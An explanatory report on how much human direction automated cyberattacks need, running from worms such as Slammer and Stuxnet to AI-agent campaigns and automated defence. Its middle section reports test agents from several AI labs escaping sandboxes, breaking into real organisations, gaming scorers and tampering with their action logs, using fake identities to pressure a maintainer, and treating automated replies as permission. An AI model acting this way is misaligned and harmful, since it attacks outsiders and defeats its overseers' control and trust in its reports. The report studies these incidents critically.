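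## How much human direction does an automated cyberattack need?

A cyberattack can run without human direction once it has begun, and some have done so since 1988. Until recently, the attacker had to write every step into the program beforehand. Attackers now also use AI agents, which are language models that use software tools and choose their own steps towards a goal. In the criminal and state campaigns that investigators have documented, people still set the goal but leave more and more of the rest to the software.

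### A worm its author could not stop

A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another without anyone having to open a file. Each copy acts by itself, so the last human decision in the attack may be one the author makes before the worm reaches its first victim.

Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released one of the first internet worms on 2 November 1988. The worm checked whether a computer already had a copy. Morris made it install another copy one time in seven even if the answer was yes, in case administrators had faked the answer. This was far too often, and copies piled up until computers slowed down or crashed. The usual estimate is that the worm infected 6,000 machines, about a tenth of the internet at the time, but nobody made a proper count.

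Morris soon wanted to stop the worm. According to the appeals court that upheld his conviction in 1991, he and a friend sent an anonymous message explaining how to kill it, but the network was so clogged that the message arrived too late.

### Slammer's first two minutes

The Slammer worm began spreading on 25 January 2003 through a flaw in Microsoft's database software. It picked internet addresses at random, so its author never chose a victim. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that the number of infected computers at first doubled every 8.5 seconds. At that rate, one infected computer would become about 133 in a minute.

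| Seconds | Doublings | Infected computers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 30 | 3.5 | 12 |
| 60 | 7.1 | 133 |
| 90 | 10.6 | 1,540 |
| 120 | 14.1 | 17,800 |

If an administrator gets an alert at the first infection, then takes a minute to read it and another to check that it is real, the worm will have reached nearly 18,000 computers before the administrator acts.

Slammer's growth slowed after about three minutes because its own traffic filled the networks it was using. It still infected more than 90 percent of vulnerable computers within ten minutes, and at least 75,000 in all. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003) says that people responded quickly, and many sites blocked the worm's traffic within an hour. This relieved the congestion but did nothing to limit the spread, because nearly every vulnerable computer was already infected. Code Red, a 2001 worm, doubled every 37 minutes, so it would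 only have tripled in an hour.

The Slammer worm carried no destructive code, but its traffic alone disabled cash machines and led airlines to cancel flights. Administrators could have prevented this by installing Microsoft's fix, which had been available for about six months.

### Limits set in advance

Stuxnet's developers tried harder to control where their worm did damage. Security researchers discovered it in 2010, after it had sabotaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, although neither has officially admitted it. The plant's control network had no internet connection, so the developers could not rely on directing the worm once it was inside.

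Stuxnet's developers described its target in the code, so the worm interfered with machinery only if it found a particular arrangement of industrial equipment. The Harpy drone also selects targets by description, but its description is much broader, since it attacks whatever radar appears. The developers also limited how many computers an infected memory stick could reach, and set a date in June 2012 after which the worm would stop spreading. These limits on spread worked much less well than the limits on damage. By September 2010 the worm had reached about 100,000 computers, according to the security company Symantec, but it was harmless on nearly all of them.

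NotPetya had no such narrow description. On 27 June 2017, attackers whom the American and British governments identify as Russian military hackers distributed it through an update to Ukrainian accounting software. That choice aimed the attack at companies doing business in Ukraine, but many of them had networks that extended far beyond the country. NotPetya spread to the Danish shipping company Maersk, the American drug maker Merck and even Rosneft, Russia's state oil company. It made data unreadable and displayed a ransom demand, though paying could not restore the data. The White House later estimated the damage at $10 billion. The attackers may not have foreseen the damage abroad, or may not have cared, but they had authorised an attack on a much larger class of victims than those in Ukraine.

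### What an AI agent adds

A worm repeats the steps its author gave it, so one fix or filter can stop every copy. An AI agent, by contrast, can "look at the result of an action and decide what to try next" (Help Net Security, *Chinese cyber spies used Claude AI to automate 90% of their attack*, 2025).

Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, recovered the log of an agent doing this in May 2026. The agent ran on the Chinese model DeepSeek, and a Chinese-speaking hacker had given it a task. It first looked for systems with one known flaw and failed to break into any. It concluded that the affected product had too few users to be worth pursuing, compared ten families of products, and switched to one with about 25,000 installations in China. It sampled roughly 100 of those and found three running vulnerable versions, but could not break into them because of their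 settings.

Il Foglio's *How AI agents end up running amok (humans are to blame)* (2026) says that no human had asked the agent to change its target. The evidence does not quite establish this, because Unit 42 recovered no instruction after the first one, but there could have been one it did not recover.

The agent did not fully compromise any target. The hacker's confirmed victims, including three organisations that lost data, came from manual attacks. When the hacker sent the agent a command, it also made the hacker's entire working folder public, which is how Unit 42 was able to read the log.

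### Three approvals in GTG-1002

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known case of an AI agent working for a state. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, detected the campaign in September 2025 and attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The operators chose about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. They told Claude they worked for security firms and were testing defences. A handful of the intrusions succeeded.

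Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. People approved three kinds of step:

- moving from reconnaissance to an actual attack
- using stolen passwords to go further into a network
- deciding which data to take and keep.

In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human for two to ten minutes. In another, Claude worked for two to six hours and the human for five to twenty minutes. The human's share of the time was around 3 to 5 percent.

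Anthropic calls this an attack "largely executed without human intervention". That fairly describes who did the work but is misleading about who was in control, since someone who does 5 percent of the work can still make the important decisions. The operators picked every target, and they were in the loop for the steps that needed approval, because Claude waited for them.

The approvals may not have been well informed, though. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, claiming to have passwords that did not work or presenting public information as a discovery. The operators had to check its claims, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Ten minutes is not long to check four hours of work. The checking was also meant to save the attackers wasted effort, and did nothing to protect the organisations under attack.

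### Can anyone check Anthropic's account?

Outsiders can check very little of Anthropic's report. Cyberattack investigators normally publish technical traces, such as the addresses of the attacking computers, so that other organisations can see whether the same group attacked them. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* points out that Anthropic published none. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* reports the same complaint from the security researcher Kevin Beaumont. It also quotes Daniel Card, who called the report a "marketing stunt", and Dan Tentler, who doubted that the attackers could get the models to do what nobody else could.

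No independent agency had confirmed the link to China when the report came out, and a Chinese embassy spokesman called it "unfounded speculation", according to Fox Business' *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations*.

Claims about automation warranted some caution. Earlier in 2025, Fox News had reported that a hacker used Claude to automate nearly every stage of a campaign against at least 17 organisations. Anthropic wrote in its November report that humans were still directing the operations in its earlier findings.

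Anthropic has the logs, so it can estimate better than anyone how much of the work Claude did, but it also has a commercial interest in people believing its models are powerful. In later campaigns, other investigators watched agents break into real systems, which largely resolves Tentler's doubt about what such models can do. Their findings can't confirm the figure of 80 to 90 percent, for which Anthropic is still the only source.

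### Less direction in 2026

The number of instructions a hacker gives is a more useful measure of human direction than a percentage of the work. Hackread's *Hacker Used Claude Code, GPT-4.1 to Exfiltrate Hundreds of Millions* describes a hacker who broke into nine Mexican government agencies between December 2025 and February 2026. The hacker supervised the attack closely, typing 1,088 prompts that produced 5,317 commands, or about five commands per prompt. In August 2026, the Reuters journalist Raphael Satter described another group's logs, in which a hacker gave terse commands and an AI agent replied with technical advice.

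By October, one hacker had needed far fewer instructions. Reuters' *How A Chinese-Speaking Hacker Used AI Agents To Breach Over 100 Companies* describes a campaign that Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, watched as it happened. The hacker gave the agents fewer than 100 Chinese characters of instructions and sent them against online shops in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan. The agents tried more than 1,200 sites and broke into over 100. TechRadar's *Chinese hacker hits over 100 company websites using AI agents* reports that the aim was lasting access to shopping and payment systems.

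Fagerland estimated that the AI models cost $5,000. That is about $4 for each site tried, so the hacker could easily afford eleven failures for every success. A successful break-in typically took 23 hours. A person working 40 hours a week would have needed more than a year for the 100 successes alone.

The agents sometimes chose what to attack as well as how. When they found no weakness in one large company's main application, they searched for other systems connected with the company and reported breaking in through one of those.

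This account is better supported than Anthropic's because Reuters identified victims from the hacker's own records and several companies acknowledged an incident. But a breach could be minor. The home appliance company SharkNinja said the agents had reached only a separate site with product support information. Reuters could not establish how much data the hacker took.

In a finding from the same month, Symantec researchers used a decoy AI service to capture the instructions for an agent that was searching for free computing power. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the agent was designed to take up to 100,000 actions without human approval, including finding its own targets. A person who spent ten seconds approving each action would need about seven working weeks. The decoy never ran the attacker's tools, so the finding shows what attackers want to build but not whether the agent could have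 completed an attack.

That September, Google had not yet seen fully autonomous attacks on real targets, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026). In November it reported that attackers had automated both finding flaws and exploiting them "without a human in the loop for the first time", according to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026). Google had found a server whose software analysed newly released security fixes to identify the flaws they repaired, then wrote and launched an attack.

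The server also held data stolen from victims. But NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* notes that Google did not say how many victims there were or show that the automated attacks had obtained the data. A comment in the software called it a "pilot". Google sells defences against such attacks.

Two other claims from July 2026 need more support. Il Foglio reports that agents with suspected links to China took more than 2,500 personnel files from Taiwan's government. Taiwan has confirmed an intrusion but has not named a culprit. According to Fidelis Security, the security company Sysdig says an agent ran a ransomware attack from the first break-in to the extortion demand with no human giving commands. Brandefense's *Agentic Ransomware* (2026) cautions that this claim rests on a single company's report.

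### Who chose what

| Attack | Goal | Targets | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slammer | Author | Random | Author, in the code |
| Stuxnet | Authors | Authors, by describing the equipment | Authors, in the code |
| GTG-1002 | Operators | Operators | Claude, with three kinds of approval |
| Unit 42's case | Hacker | Agent, apparently | Agent |
| Reuters' case | Hacker | Hacker chose the countries and type of site; agents found connected systems | Agents |
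| Symantec's case | Attacker | Agent, by design | Agent, by design |
| Google's case | Attacker | Unclear, but the attacker seemed interested in French websites | Software |

People chose the goal of each of these attacks, but no one ordered a separate attack on the AI company Hugging Face, which PBS attributes to hundreds of OpenAI's own agents.

The newer campaigns differ most from GTG-1002 in how they choose targets. GTG-1002's operators named about 30 organisations, whereas a hacker who asks for online shops in four countries could hit a pharmacy as easily as a clothes shop. Some attackers do set limits. In September 2026, a hacker used hundreds of agents against print-management software. GreyNoise, a security company, found that the hacker drew up target lists and tried to exclude certain organisations. The agents still broke into 395 identified organisations in 48 countries.

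### How long defenders have

Agents are often much slower than worms. Twenty-three hours of probing gives a defender a reasonable chance to notice, and Google says that current tools sacrifice stealth for speed, leaving traces that make them easier to detect. But a small shop may have nobody watching its website, and the final stage can be very fast. NDTV reports that the hacker in the print-management campaign broke into at least 11 organisations within 26 seconds. SC Media reports that the hacker took full control of an American high school's network seven minutes after getting in, though the hacker gained full control of only 12 victims' networks.

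Preparation has become faster too. The same hacker went from an empty workspace to the first real victim in just under four hours. Slammer's victims had about six months to install a fix before the worm spread. If an attacker can use a newly released fix to find the flaw and build an attack in four hours, a company that installs updates once a week will usually be too late.

The company that hosts an agent's language model can also intervene, by cutting off the agent's access to the model. A worm doesn't need a hosted model, because it runs on its victims' computers. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for breaking its rules on cyberattacks. OpenAI disabled an account that it believes belonged to the hacker in Unit 42's case, but by then the hacker was relying mainly on DeepSeek. The agent that Symantec captured was built to run on models hijacked from strangers,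 so banning the attacker's account would not have stopped it.

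## How did AI companies' own agents come to attack real systems in 2026?

The hackers in the previous section intended to break into someone's network, even when they let an agent choose the target. In 2026, agents run by AI companies broke into organisations that nobody at those companies had meant to attack. Most of the known cases happened during tests of the agents' hacking ability, in which staff told the agents to attack but intended them to hit a mock target inside the test.

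Such tests usually run in a sandbox, a computing environment isolated from other systems. OpenAI's agents broke out of their sandbox. Anthropic's test was connected to the internet by mistake, while the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, deliberately connected its test. All three organisations had switched off the filters that block dangerous activity in the public versions of the models, to measure the most the models could do.

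### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, which it had trained to be highly persistent, on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. Each task gives the agent a description of a software flaw, which it must use to break in and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves success. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, no model had ever solved 198 of the tasks. Some are probably impossible, because not every flaw gives an attacker a way in.

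The agents were supposed to work separately and offline, but they exploited weaknesses in an internal service to exchange messages and reach the internet. OpenAI invited METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files. It found that about 700 of those 1,200 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

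Unsolved tasks seem to have driven much of this. They made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages.

Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran their own commands on Hugging Face's live servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They gained administrative control over several groups of machines less than 13 hours after gaining access to one server.

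OpenAI says the agents were trying to cheat by finding the solutions, but METR thinks they were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked. METR says the agents had found a way to produce the correct flag for any task within hours, but assumed in their written reasoning that the scorer would disqualify a flag obtained in the wrong way. METR believes OpenAI had never built that check. If so, the 700 agents that attacked a real company to get round it could have passed with the flags they already had.

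METR's explanation is more detailed because it draws on about 1,300 transcripts of what individual agents did and reasoned. But its three investigators had only six days at OpenAI and left much of the reading to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. The disagreement matters in practice because keeping answers off the internet would remove the temptation OpenAI describes but do little about agents trying to study the scorer.

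### The warnings OpenAI had

On 8 May, an agent whose task depended on files it couldn't open tried to get internet access through the same internal service. By 26 May other agents had succeeded, and around then an OpenAI team saw an agent online when it should not have been. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym, and the people on call advised that the test didn't need to be stopped.

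The internal service crashed on 4 July. The next day, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service, closed the weaknesses it knew about and resumed the tests on 7 July. Agents regained internet access the next day.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on others. The June alert came two weeks before the first break-in at Hugging Face. The people on call considered it in good time but misjudged it, so a faster reaction would not have helped much. They may not have been able to judge it properly, since OpenAI says its incident-response leaders did not yet understand the significance of the messages between agents.

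OpenAI eventually caught its agents because they also attacked OpenAI. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had suffered an intrusion, and the next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether its own data was affected. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI's staff to investigate agents in its research network. They found login credentials for Hugging Face among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials while dealing with its break-in, which showed OpenAI that it was probably responsible. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls this his favourite detail.

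### Anthropic's test was open all along

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. In six of them, Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

Irregular, an outside company, provided the test environment. Claude was told that everything was a simulation and that it had no internet access, and its instructions did not limit where it could look for the flag. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the machines did have internet access, so Claude could get online without escaping the test environment.

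Anthropic's three models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 was attacking a fictional company that happened to share its name with a real website. In four runs it broke into the real company, and in at least one it reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four, it eventually wrote in its reasoning that the system was real, but it carried on.

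Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public package repository, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into its network. Early in the run, the model had written in its reasoning that doing this on the real internet would be an attack and "NOT okay". It then concluded that it must be in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks gave the year as 2026.

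An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped by itself once it worked out that the company was unrelated to the exercise.

Anthropic says the pattern is consistent with newer models behaving better, but warns against concluding much from three incidents. That caution is justified because each model faced a different situation. Opus 4.7 might have stopped in the third, and the research model might have carried on in the first.

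### AISI's 122 runs

On 28 July AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving one of its test systems. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test in which seven models tried to break into simulated networks over 122 runs. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

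Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five. That figure is less reliable than it looks because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, as well as accounts that later agents found and used. A single agent took most of the actions in one sustained effort.

That agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer into approving the change, and when someone publicly challenged the code, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the change. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but says in several cases only people's vigilance prevented it.

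In some runs, faulty instructions made the task seem impossible without going out of bounds. AISI doesn't think this fully explains the behaviour, because agents also went out of bounds in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended.

### How long it took people to find out

The table lists the main cases. For AISI's test, the fourth column shows when AISI learned of the activity, because AISI was running other companies' models.

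| Agents | What people had asked for | What the agents did | When staff learned | When the victim was told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's two models | Exploit flaws in test software | Broke into Hugging Face, 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July; it had already found the break-in |
| Opus 4.7 | Find a flag at a fictional company | Broke into a real company of the same name | 23–24 July | Notice sent 27 July |
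| Mythos 5 | Find a flag in a fictional setting | Published malicious code that 15 systems ran | 23–24 July | Notice sent 27 July |
| Anthropic's research model | Find a flag in a fictional setting | Broke into a company's application | 23–24 July | Notice sent 27 July |
| Mainly Mythos 5, in AISI's test | Break into a simulated network | Tried to plant code in a real project, 25–28 July | 28 July | Before AISI published its report |

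AISI was the quickest to respond, ending every run and isolating the machines involved within an hour of the alert. Anthropic was much slower. Its earliest incidents dated from April, and it found them only when it reviewed old transcripts. It had made contact with two of the three organisations by 30 July, and neither had noticed anything.

Australia's case also took months to become public. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that the agent accessed public and non-public files, and that in late September Prime Minister Anthony Albanese confirmed the break-in.

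Tests run by Irregular also led to cases involving models from Meta and Google. Reuters reported on 5 August that the Meta model had hacked another company, and AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) lists that report among recent incidents.

Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic could in principle have stopped a run at any moment, which would put them on the loop. But in Anthropic's three incidents, the humans were out of the loop because no one was reading the transcripts as they came in, so no one knew there was an attack to stop.

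### Did the agents exceed their authority?

These incidents can be read as agents doing things they had no permission to do, or as the predictable result of people giving agents an open-ended task, powerful tools and weak limits. OpenAI concluded that the Hugging Face breach was a failure of alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches what its developer intends) as much as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. Anthropic, by contrast, considers its own incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure.

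Anthropic has an obvious interest in blaming the set-up instead of the model, but its explanation fits much of what happened. Its models had been told to attack, given no stated limits on where to look, and wrongly assured that nothing around them was real. A person given the same briefing might well have attacked the wrong company at first. The explanation is much weaker for the four runs in which Opus 4.7 recognised a real system and kept attacking it. Anthropic also accepts that a human participant who went to the same lengths as Mythos 5 would probably have realised that this was no longer an exercise.

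False beliefs explain less of what OpenAI's agents did. METR found that the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face even though they recognised it was outside their tasks. They also tried to tamper with the records of their actions, because they expected the scorer to check those records.

But OpenAI had partly taught its models to behave this way. During training, models are rewarded for completing tasks, which makes them more likely to repeat whatever they did. One agent, which had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, got into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received the reward. Nobody had told the research model to ignore its limits, but it was repeatedly rewarded for doing so. OpenAI's later review found that this kind of out-of-bounds probing became more common over one of the training runs that produced the model.

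The limits in AISI's test depended partly on how the instructions were worded. OpenAI points out that they named the networks the agents could attack and listed several systems as out of scope. AISI admits that it did not specifically tell the agents to avoid attacks over the internet or attempts to deceive people. A professional hired to test one company's network would know without being told that other companies are off limits, and AISI had assumed much the same of models with alignment training. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier calls what happened instead "genie behavior", presumably after the spirit that grants a wish in a way the wisher never intended.

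The best evidence that weak limits explain the incident comes from OpenAI's later experiments with stronger ones. When OpenAI ran ExploitGym with the instructions and software that surround its public products, the models' tendency to compromise outside infrastructure fell, in some comparisons by more than a factor of 100. The experiments are preliminary, and OpenAI has an interest in showing that its products are safe after such an incident. Even so, a drop that large would be hard to explain if the models tried to break out regardless of their instructions.

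Better limits probably would have prevented most of the harm, and people were responsible for setting them. The agents' behaviour was still unacceptable, because a model that attacks outsiders whenever its instructions have a gap is unsafe for any task whose instructions might have one.

### When an agent asks permission and nobody answers

AISI tested how clearer instructions affected GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's next major model, before its public release. This time other language models simulated the whole environment, including the internet, so nothing the agent did could reach a real system. The filters were off again. AISI watched for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker plants malicious code in software that the intended target uses.

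| Model | Runs with a completed supply-chain attack |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% |

AISI then told Astra explicitly that it could attack only the local systems on a list. The clearer wording evidently helped, but the model still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated outside target.

Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the two older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement. Help Net Security reports that Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply probably came from a machine. Astra attacked more often than either older model, and no human had approved its attacks, though a developer who saw only its requests might have found them reassuring.

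AISI says the study's main weakness is that Astra may have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently because of them. A model that believes it is in a simulation may attack more freely. But Mythos 5 had concluded that the real internet was a simulation, so such a belief does little to protect outsiders.

OpenAI, however, reports in its safety documentation that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope. The two findings could both be right if Astra stays within its limits in everyday work but not in a hacking exercise with its filters off. AISI's result would then be a good guide to what may happen in the next test, but not to what ordinary customers will see.

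### Pauses, investigations and a stronger successor

On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, and of models derived from it. Anthropic had stopped its cyber tests two days earlier, and OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) records that Anthropic also temporarily halted training. AISI began building monitoring that can flag or block an agent's actions during a test. It now requires staff to justify internet access for each evaluation, whereas such access was previously the default in this kind of test.

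OpenAI now also expects its on-call teams to pause worrying activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alarm is false. Its monitoring system is meant to notify them within 30 minutes of detecting the activity, so a pause should come within an hour, compared with the nearly 13 hours the agents needed to spread through Hugging Face. Pausing when unsure probably matters more than the speed, because in June the test continued while staff were still unsure what they were seeing. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach, but nobody outside the company has confirmed this.

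The pauses did not stop newer models from arriving. OpenAI suspended the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra in September because existing safeguards might not be enough for future models, according to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*. By 1 December AISI had published its tests of a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

An Australian inquiry, a US Federal Trade Commission probe and a reported lawsuit in California could settle questions that the voluntary reports leave open. OpenAI invited METR to see its records, on terms that let the company remove non-public information from the published report. METR says the report discloses any removal that was important to its conclusions. An investigator with legal powers would not need an invitation, and could also ask why the test continued after 27 June, a question outside METR's remit.

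AISI's December test used a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Its designers gave it strong defences and deliberately included no way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the model broke in on all 12 attempts. A typical run took about 15 hours and cost $168. AISI had expected the network to withstand every model released in 2026.

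AISI had requested this attack, and the filters were again off. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre also cautions, in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, that the result is not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. But a sandbox is also a defended network, and the people running it have not always been watching. GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the Hugging Face attack, failed every attempt at Zero Energy. The sandboxes that hold its successors will need to be considerably stronger than the one its agents escaped.

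## May defenders let machines strike back?

The hacker who broke into at least 11 organisations within 26 seconds left their staff no time to approve a response. Much of cyber defence already works without human approval. Hardly anyone objects when software blocks a suspicious connection, but people do object when the response reaches a computer that belongs to someone else.

### Where the defender's authority ends

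| Response | Whose system it changes | Who can authorise it | What a mistake can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block traffic | The defender's | The defender | Shut out a customer |
| Isolate a machine | The defender's | The defender | Take a hospital's records offline |
| Repair software | The defender's | The defender | Break a working program |
| Disrupt the attacker's infrastructure | Often a third party's | The owner, a court or a government | Shut down an innocent business |
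| Retaliate | The attacker's, if the defender has identified it correctly | A government | Harm a stranger, perhaps abroad |

A defender can authorise the first three responses in advance. The FBI launched a campaign on 30 November 2026 that encourages this. MeriTalk's *FBI Launches 90-Day Countershift Cyber Defense Campaign* reports that the FBI advises organisations to decide beforehand who can act in an emergency, because some attackers have gained privileged access in under three hours. The FBI also advises them to require human approval for important decisions by AI tools. These recommendations can conflict, since disconnecting a hospital's records is an important decision that may have to be made in minutes. The hospital could list the machines that software may disconnect by itself, and name someone who can approve other disconnections at any hour.

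Defenders who go further need someone else's permission, even when they aim to help. In August 2003 an unknown programmer released Welchia, a worm that broke into computers, deleted another worm called Blaster and installed Microsoft's fix. Welchia's traffic clogged networks and disrupted check-in at Air Canada.

The company that hosts an attacker's server can switch it off because it owns the machine, whereas the victim would have to break in. Instead of breaking in, Microsoft has used civil lawsuits since 2011 to take down botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers, according to Mondaq's *Is The Cyber Posse A Good Idea?* (2026). When Microsoft took down a botnet called Citadel in 2013, critics said it had harmed innocent third parties. The Swiss project abuse.ch complained that Microsoft had seized hundreds of internet domains that security researchers were already using to study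 the botnet.

Police can seek a court's permission too. In April 2021 the FBI obtained a warrant to delete hackers' back doors from hundreds of private mail servers in the United States, and it tried to tell the owners afterwards. According to Mondaq's *Declassified*, the strategy the FBI released in September 2026 includes court-authorised tools for remote disruption and AI agents whose work humans review.

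### Software that repairs software

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has run two contests in which machines had to find and fix software flaws by themselves. The first, the Cyber Grand Challenge, ended in 2016 with seven machines attacking one another and defending themselves. *ATLANTIS* (2025), which describes the system that won the later contest, calls the first a proof of concept because it used simplified programs on an artificial computer architecture. In the first contest, a machine lost points while its service was offline for installing a repaired program, so it had to decide whether the flaw was worth fixing, as businesses do when an update needs a restart.

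The AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, used real open-source software. According to *PatchIsland* (2026), teams could not intervene in their systems after deploying them. The counts below come from DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) and CyberScoop.

| Flaws | Present | Found | Patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted by the organisers | 63 | 54 | 43 |
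| Real, in C code | Unknown | 6 | 0 |
| Real, in Java code | Unknown | 12 | 11 |

Together, the seven systems found 86 percent of the planted flaws, compared with 37 percent at the semifinal a year earlier, and patched 68 percent. Early news reports give lower percentages because DARPA's first count of planted flaws was higher, at 70. A company that installed only one of the systems should expect it to find and patch fewer flaws. Nobody knows how many real flaws the systems missed.

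Teams in the contest submitted patches in 45 minutes on average, at a cost of about $152 per task. That is fast enough to matter against a hacker who needs nearly four hours to go from an empty workspace to a first victim. But the organisers checked the patches by hand after the contest, and a bad patch could not break anything in use. *SoK* (2026), a review of the contest, credits the teams with technical advances but identifies limitations that it leaves to future research.

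Google reported in October 2025 that its repair agent, CodeMender, had contributed 72 fixes to open-source projects in six months. Google's researchers reviewed every fix before submitting it. Today's models are much better at finding flaws and would probably beat the 2025 results, but faster patching also gives human reviewers more to check.

### The CrowdStrike outage

Customers of CrowdStrike, an American security company, let its Falcon software download new instructions for recognising threats without asking each time. Falcon runs in the core of Windows, where it can stop malicious programs but a fault can crash the whole machine.

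On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike distributed a faulty file of these instructions. By the company's account, the file made Falcon look for a 21st input when it had only 20, and the resulting memory error crashed Windows. A program meant to check the file before release also had a fault and let it through.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that it had affected 8.5 million computers, more than a hundred times as many as the Slammer worm is known to have infected. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed operations. Many computers crashed on every restart before they could download the correction, so staff had to repair them by hand.

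No one had attacked anything, and every customer had authorised the updates by installing Falcon. That permission made the updates lawful but not safe. Asking each customer to approve the file would hardly have helped, because few could have spotted the fault. Sending it to a small group of computers first would have helped, and CrowdStrike now releases such files in stages. If the company watches the first group for an hour, everyone else waits an hour longer for protection. That delay seems worthwhile against most threats, but a worm as fast as Slammer would finish spreading before the hour was up.

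### Would automatic counterattack work?

In August 2014 Edward Snowden, who had leaked secrets of the National Security Agency (NSA), told Wired magazine about an NSA programme called MonsterMind. Reason's *New Snowden Profile in Wired Reveals New NSA Secrets Like 'MonsterMind'* quotes the claim that the software would watch internet traffic for signs of an attack on the United States, block it, and then "automatically fire back, with no human involvement."

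The evidence for this is thin. Snowden was the only named source, and even his account doesn't establish that the programme ever ran. The article describes it as "in the works", in a passage that Techdirt's *Snowden* (2014) reproduces. Wired's *Meet MonsterMind, the NSA Bot That Could Wage Cyberwar Autonomously* (2014) is more cautious about retaliation, which it presents as something the system "could be used" for. MonsterMind is more useful as an example of the idea than as a proven case.

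The argument for automatic counterattack is speed. Disabling the source of an attack protects other networks as well as the defender's own, which blocking the attack does not. The Slammer worm spread so fast that disabling a single infected machine early would have prevented a great many other infections. But that machine would have belonged to another victim, so a fast counterattack would almost always hit an innocent person's computer in the kind of case where it would do the most good.

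Snowden raised the same problem. He said that attackers often route their traffic through innocent countries, and that someone in China could make an attack seem to come from Russia, so the United States could end up "shooting back at a Russian hospital."

An attacker can easily forge a return address when the attack needs no reply, as with the Slammer worm, which fitted into a single packet of data. A hacker exploring a network needs replies, so the return address is usually real, but it may belong to a computer the hacker has hijacked. Even if the defender's software identifies the address correctly, it can then be wrong about who is responsible.

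A system that responds to 10,000 attacks a day and strikes the right machine 99 percent of the time would hit 100 wrong machines daily. An attacker who learned how it worked could raise that number by forging more addresses, and could choose which hospital or power company the system hit. If two countries had such systems, a forged attack could start an exchange of cyberattacks that nobody had ordered.

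The need for speed is also a much better reason to automate blocking than retaliation. A defender has to block a data theft before the files leave, but a counterattack meant to punish or deter will work about as well a week later, when investigators may know who was behind the attack. Striking back immediately could be justified if the attacker is about to copy stolen files from one server to another, but the defender would need to be sure whose server it was hitting.

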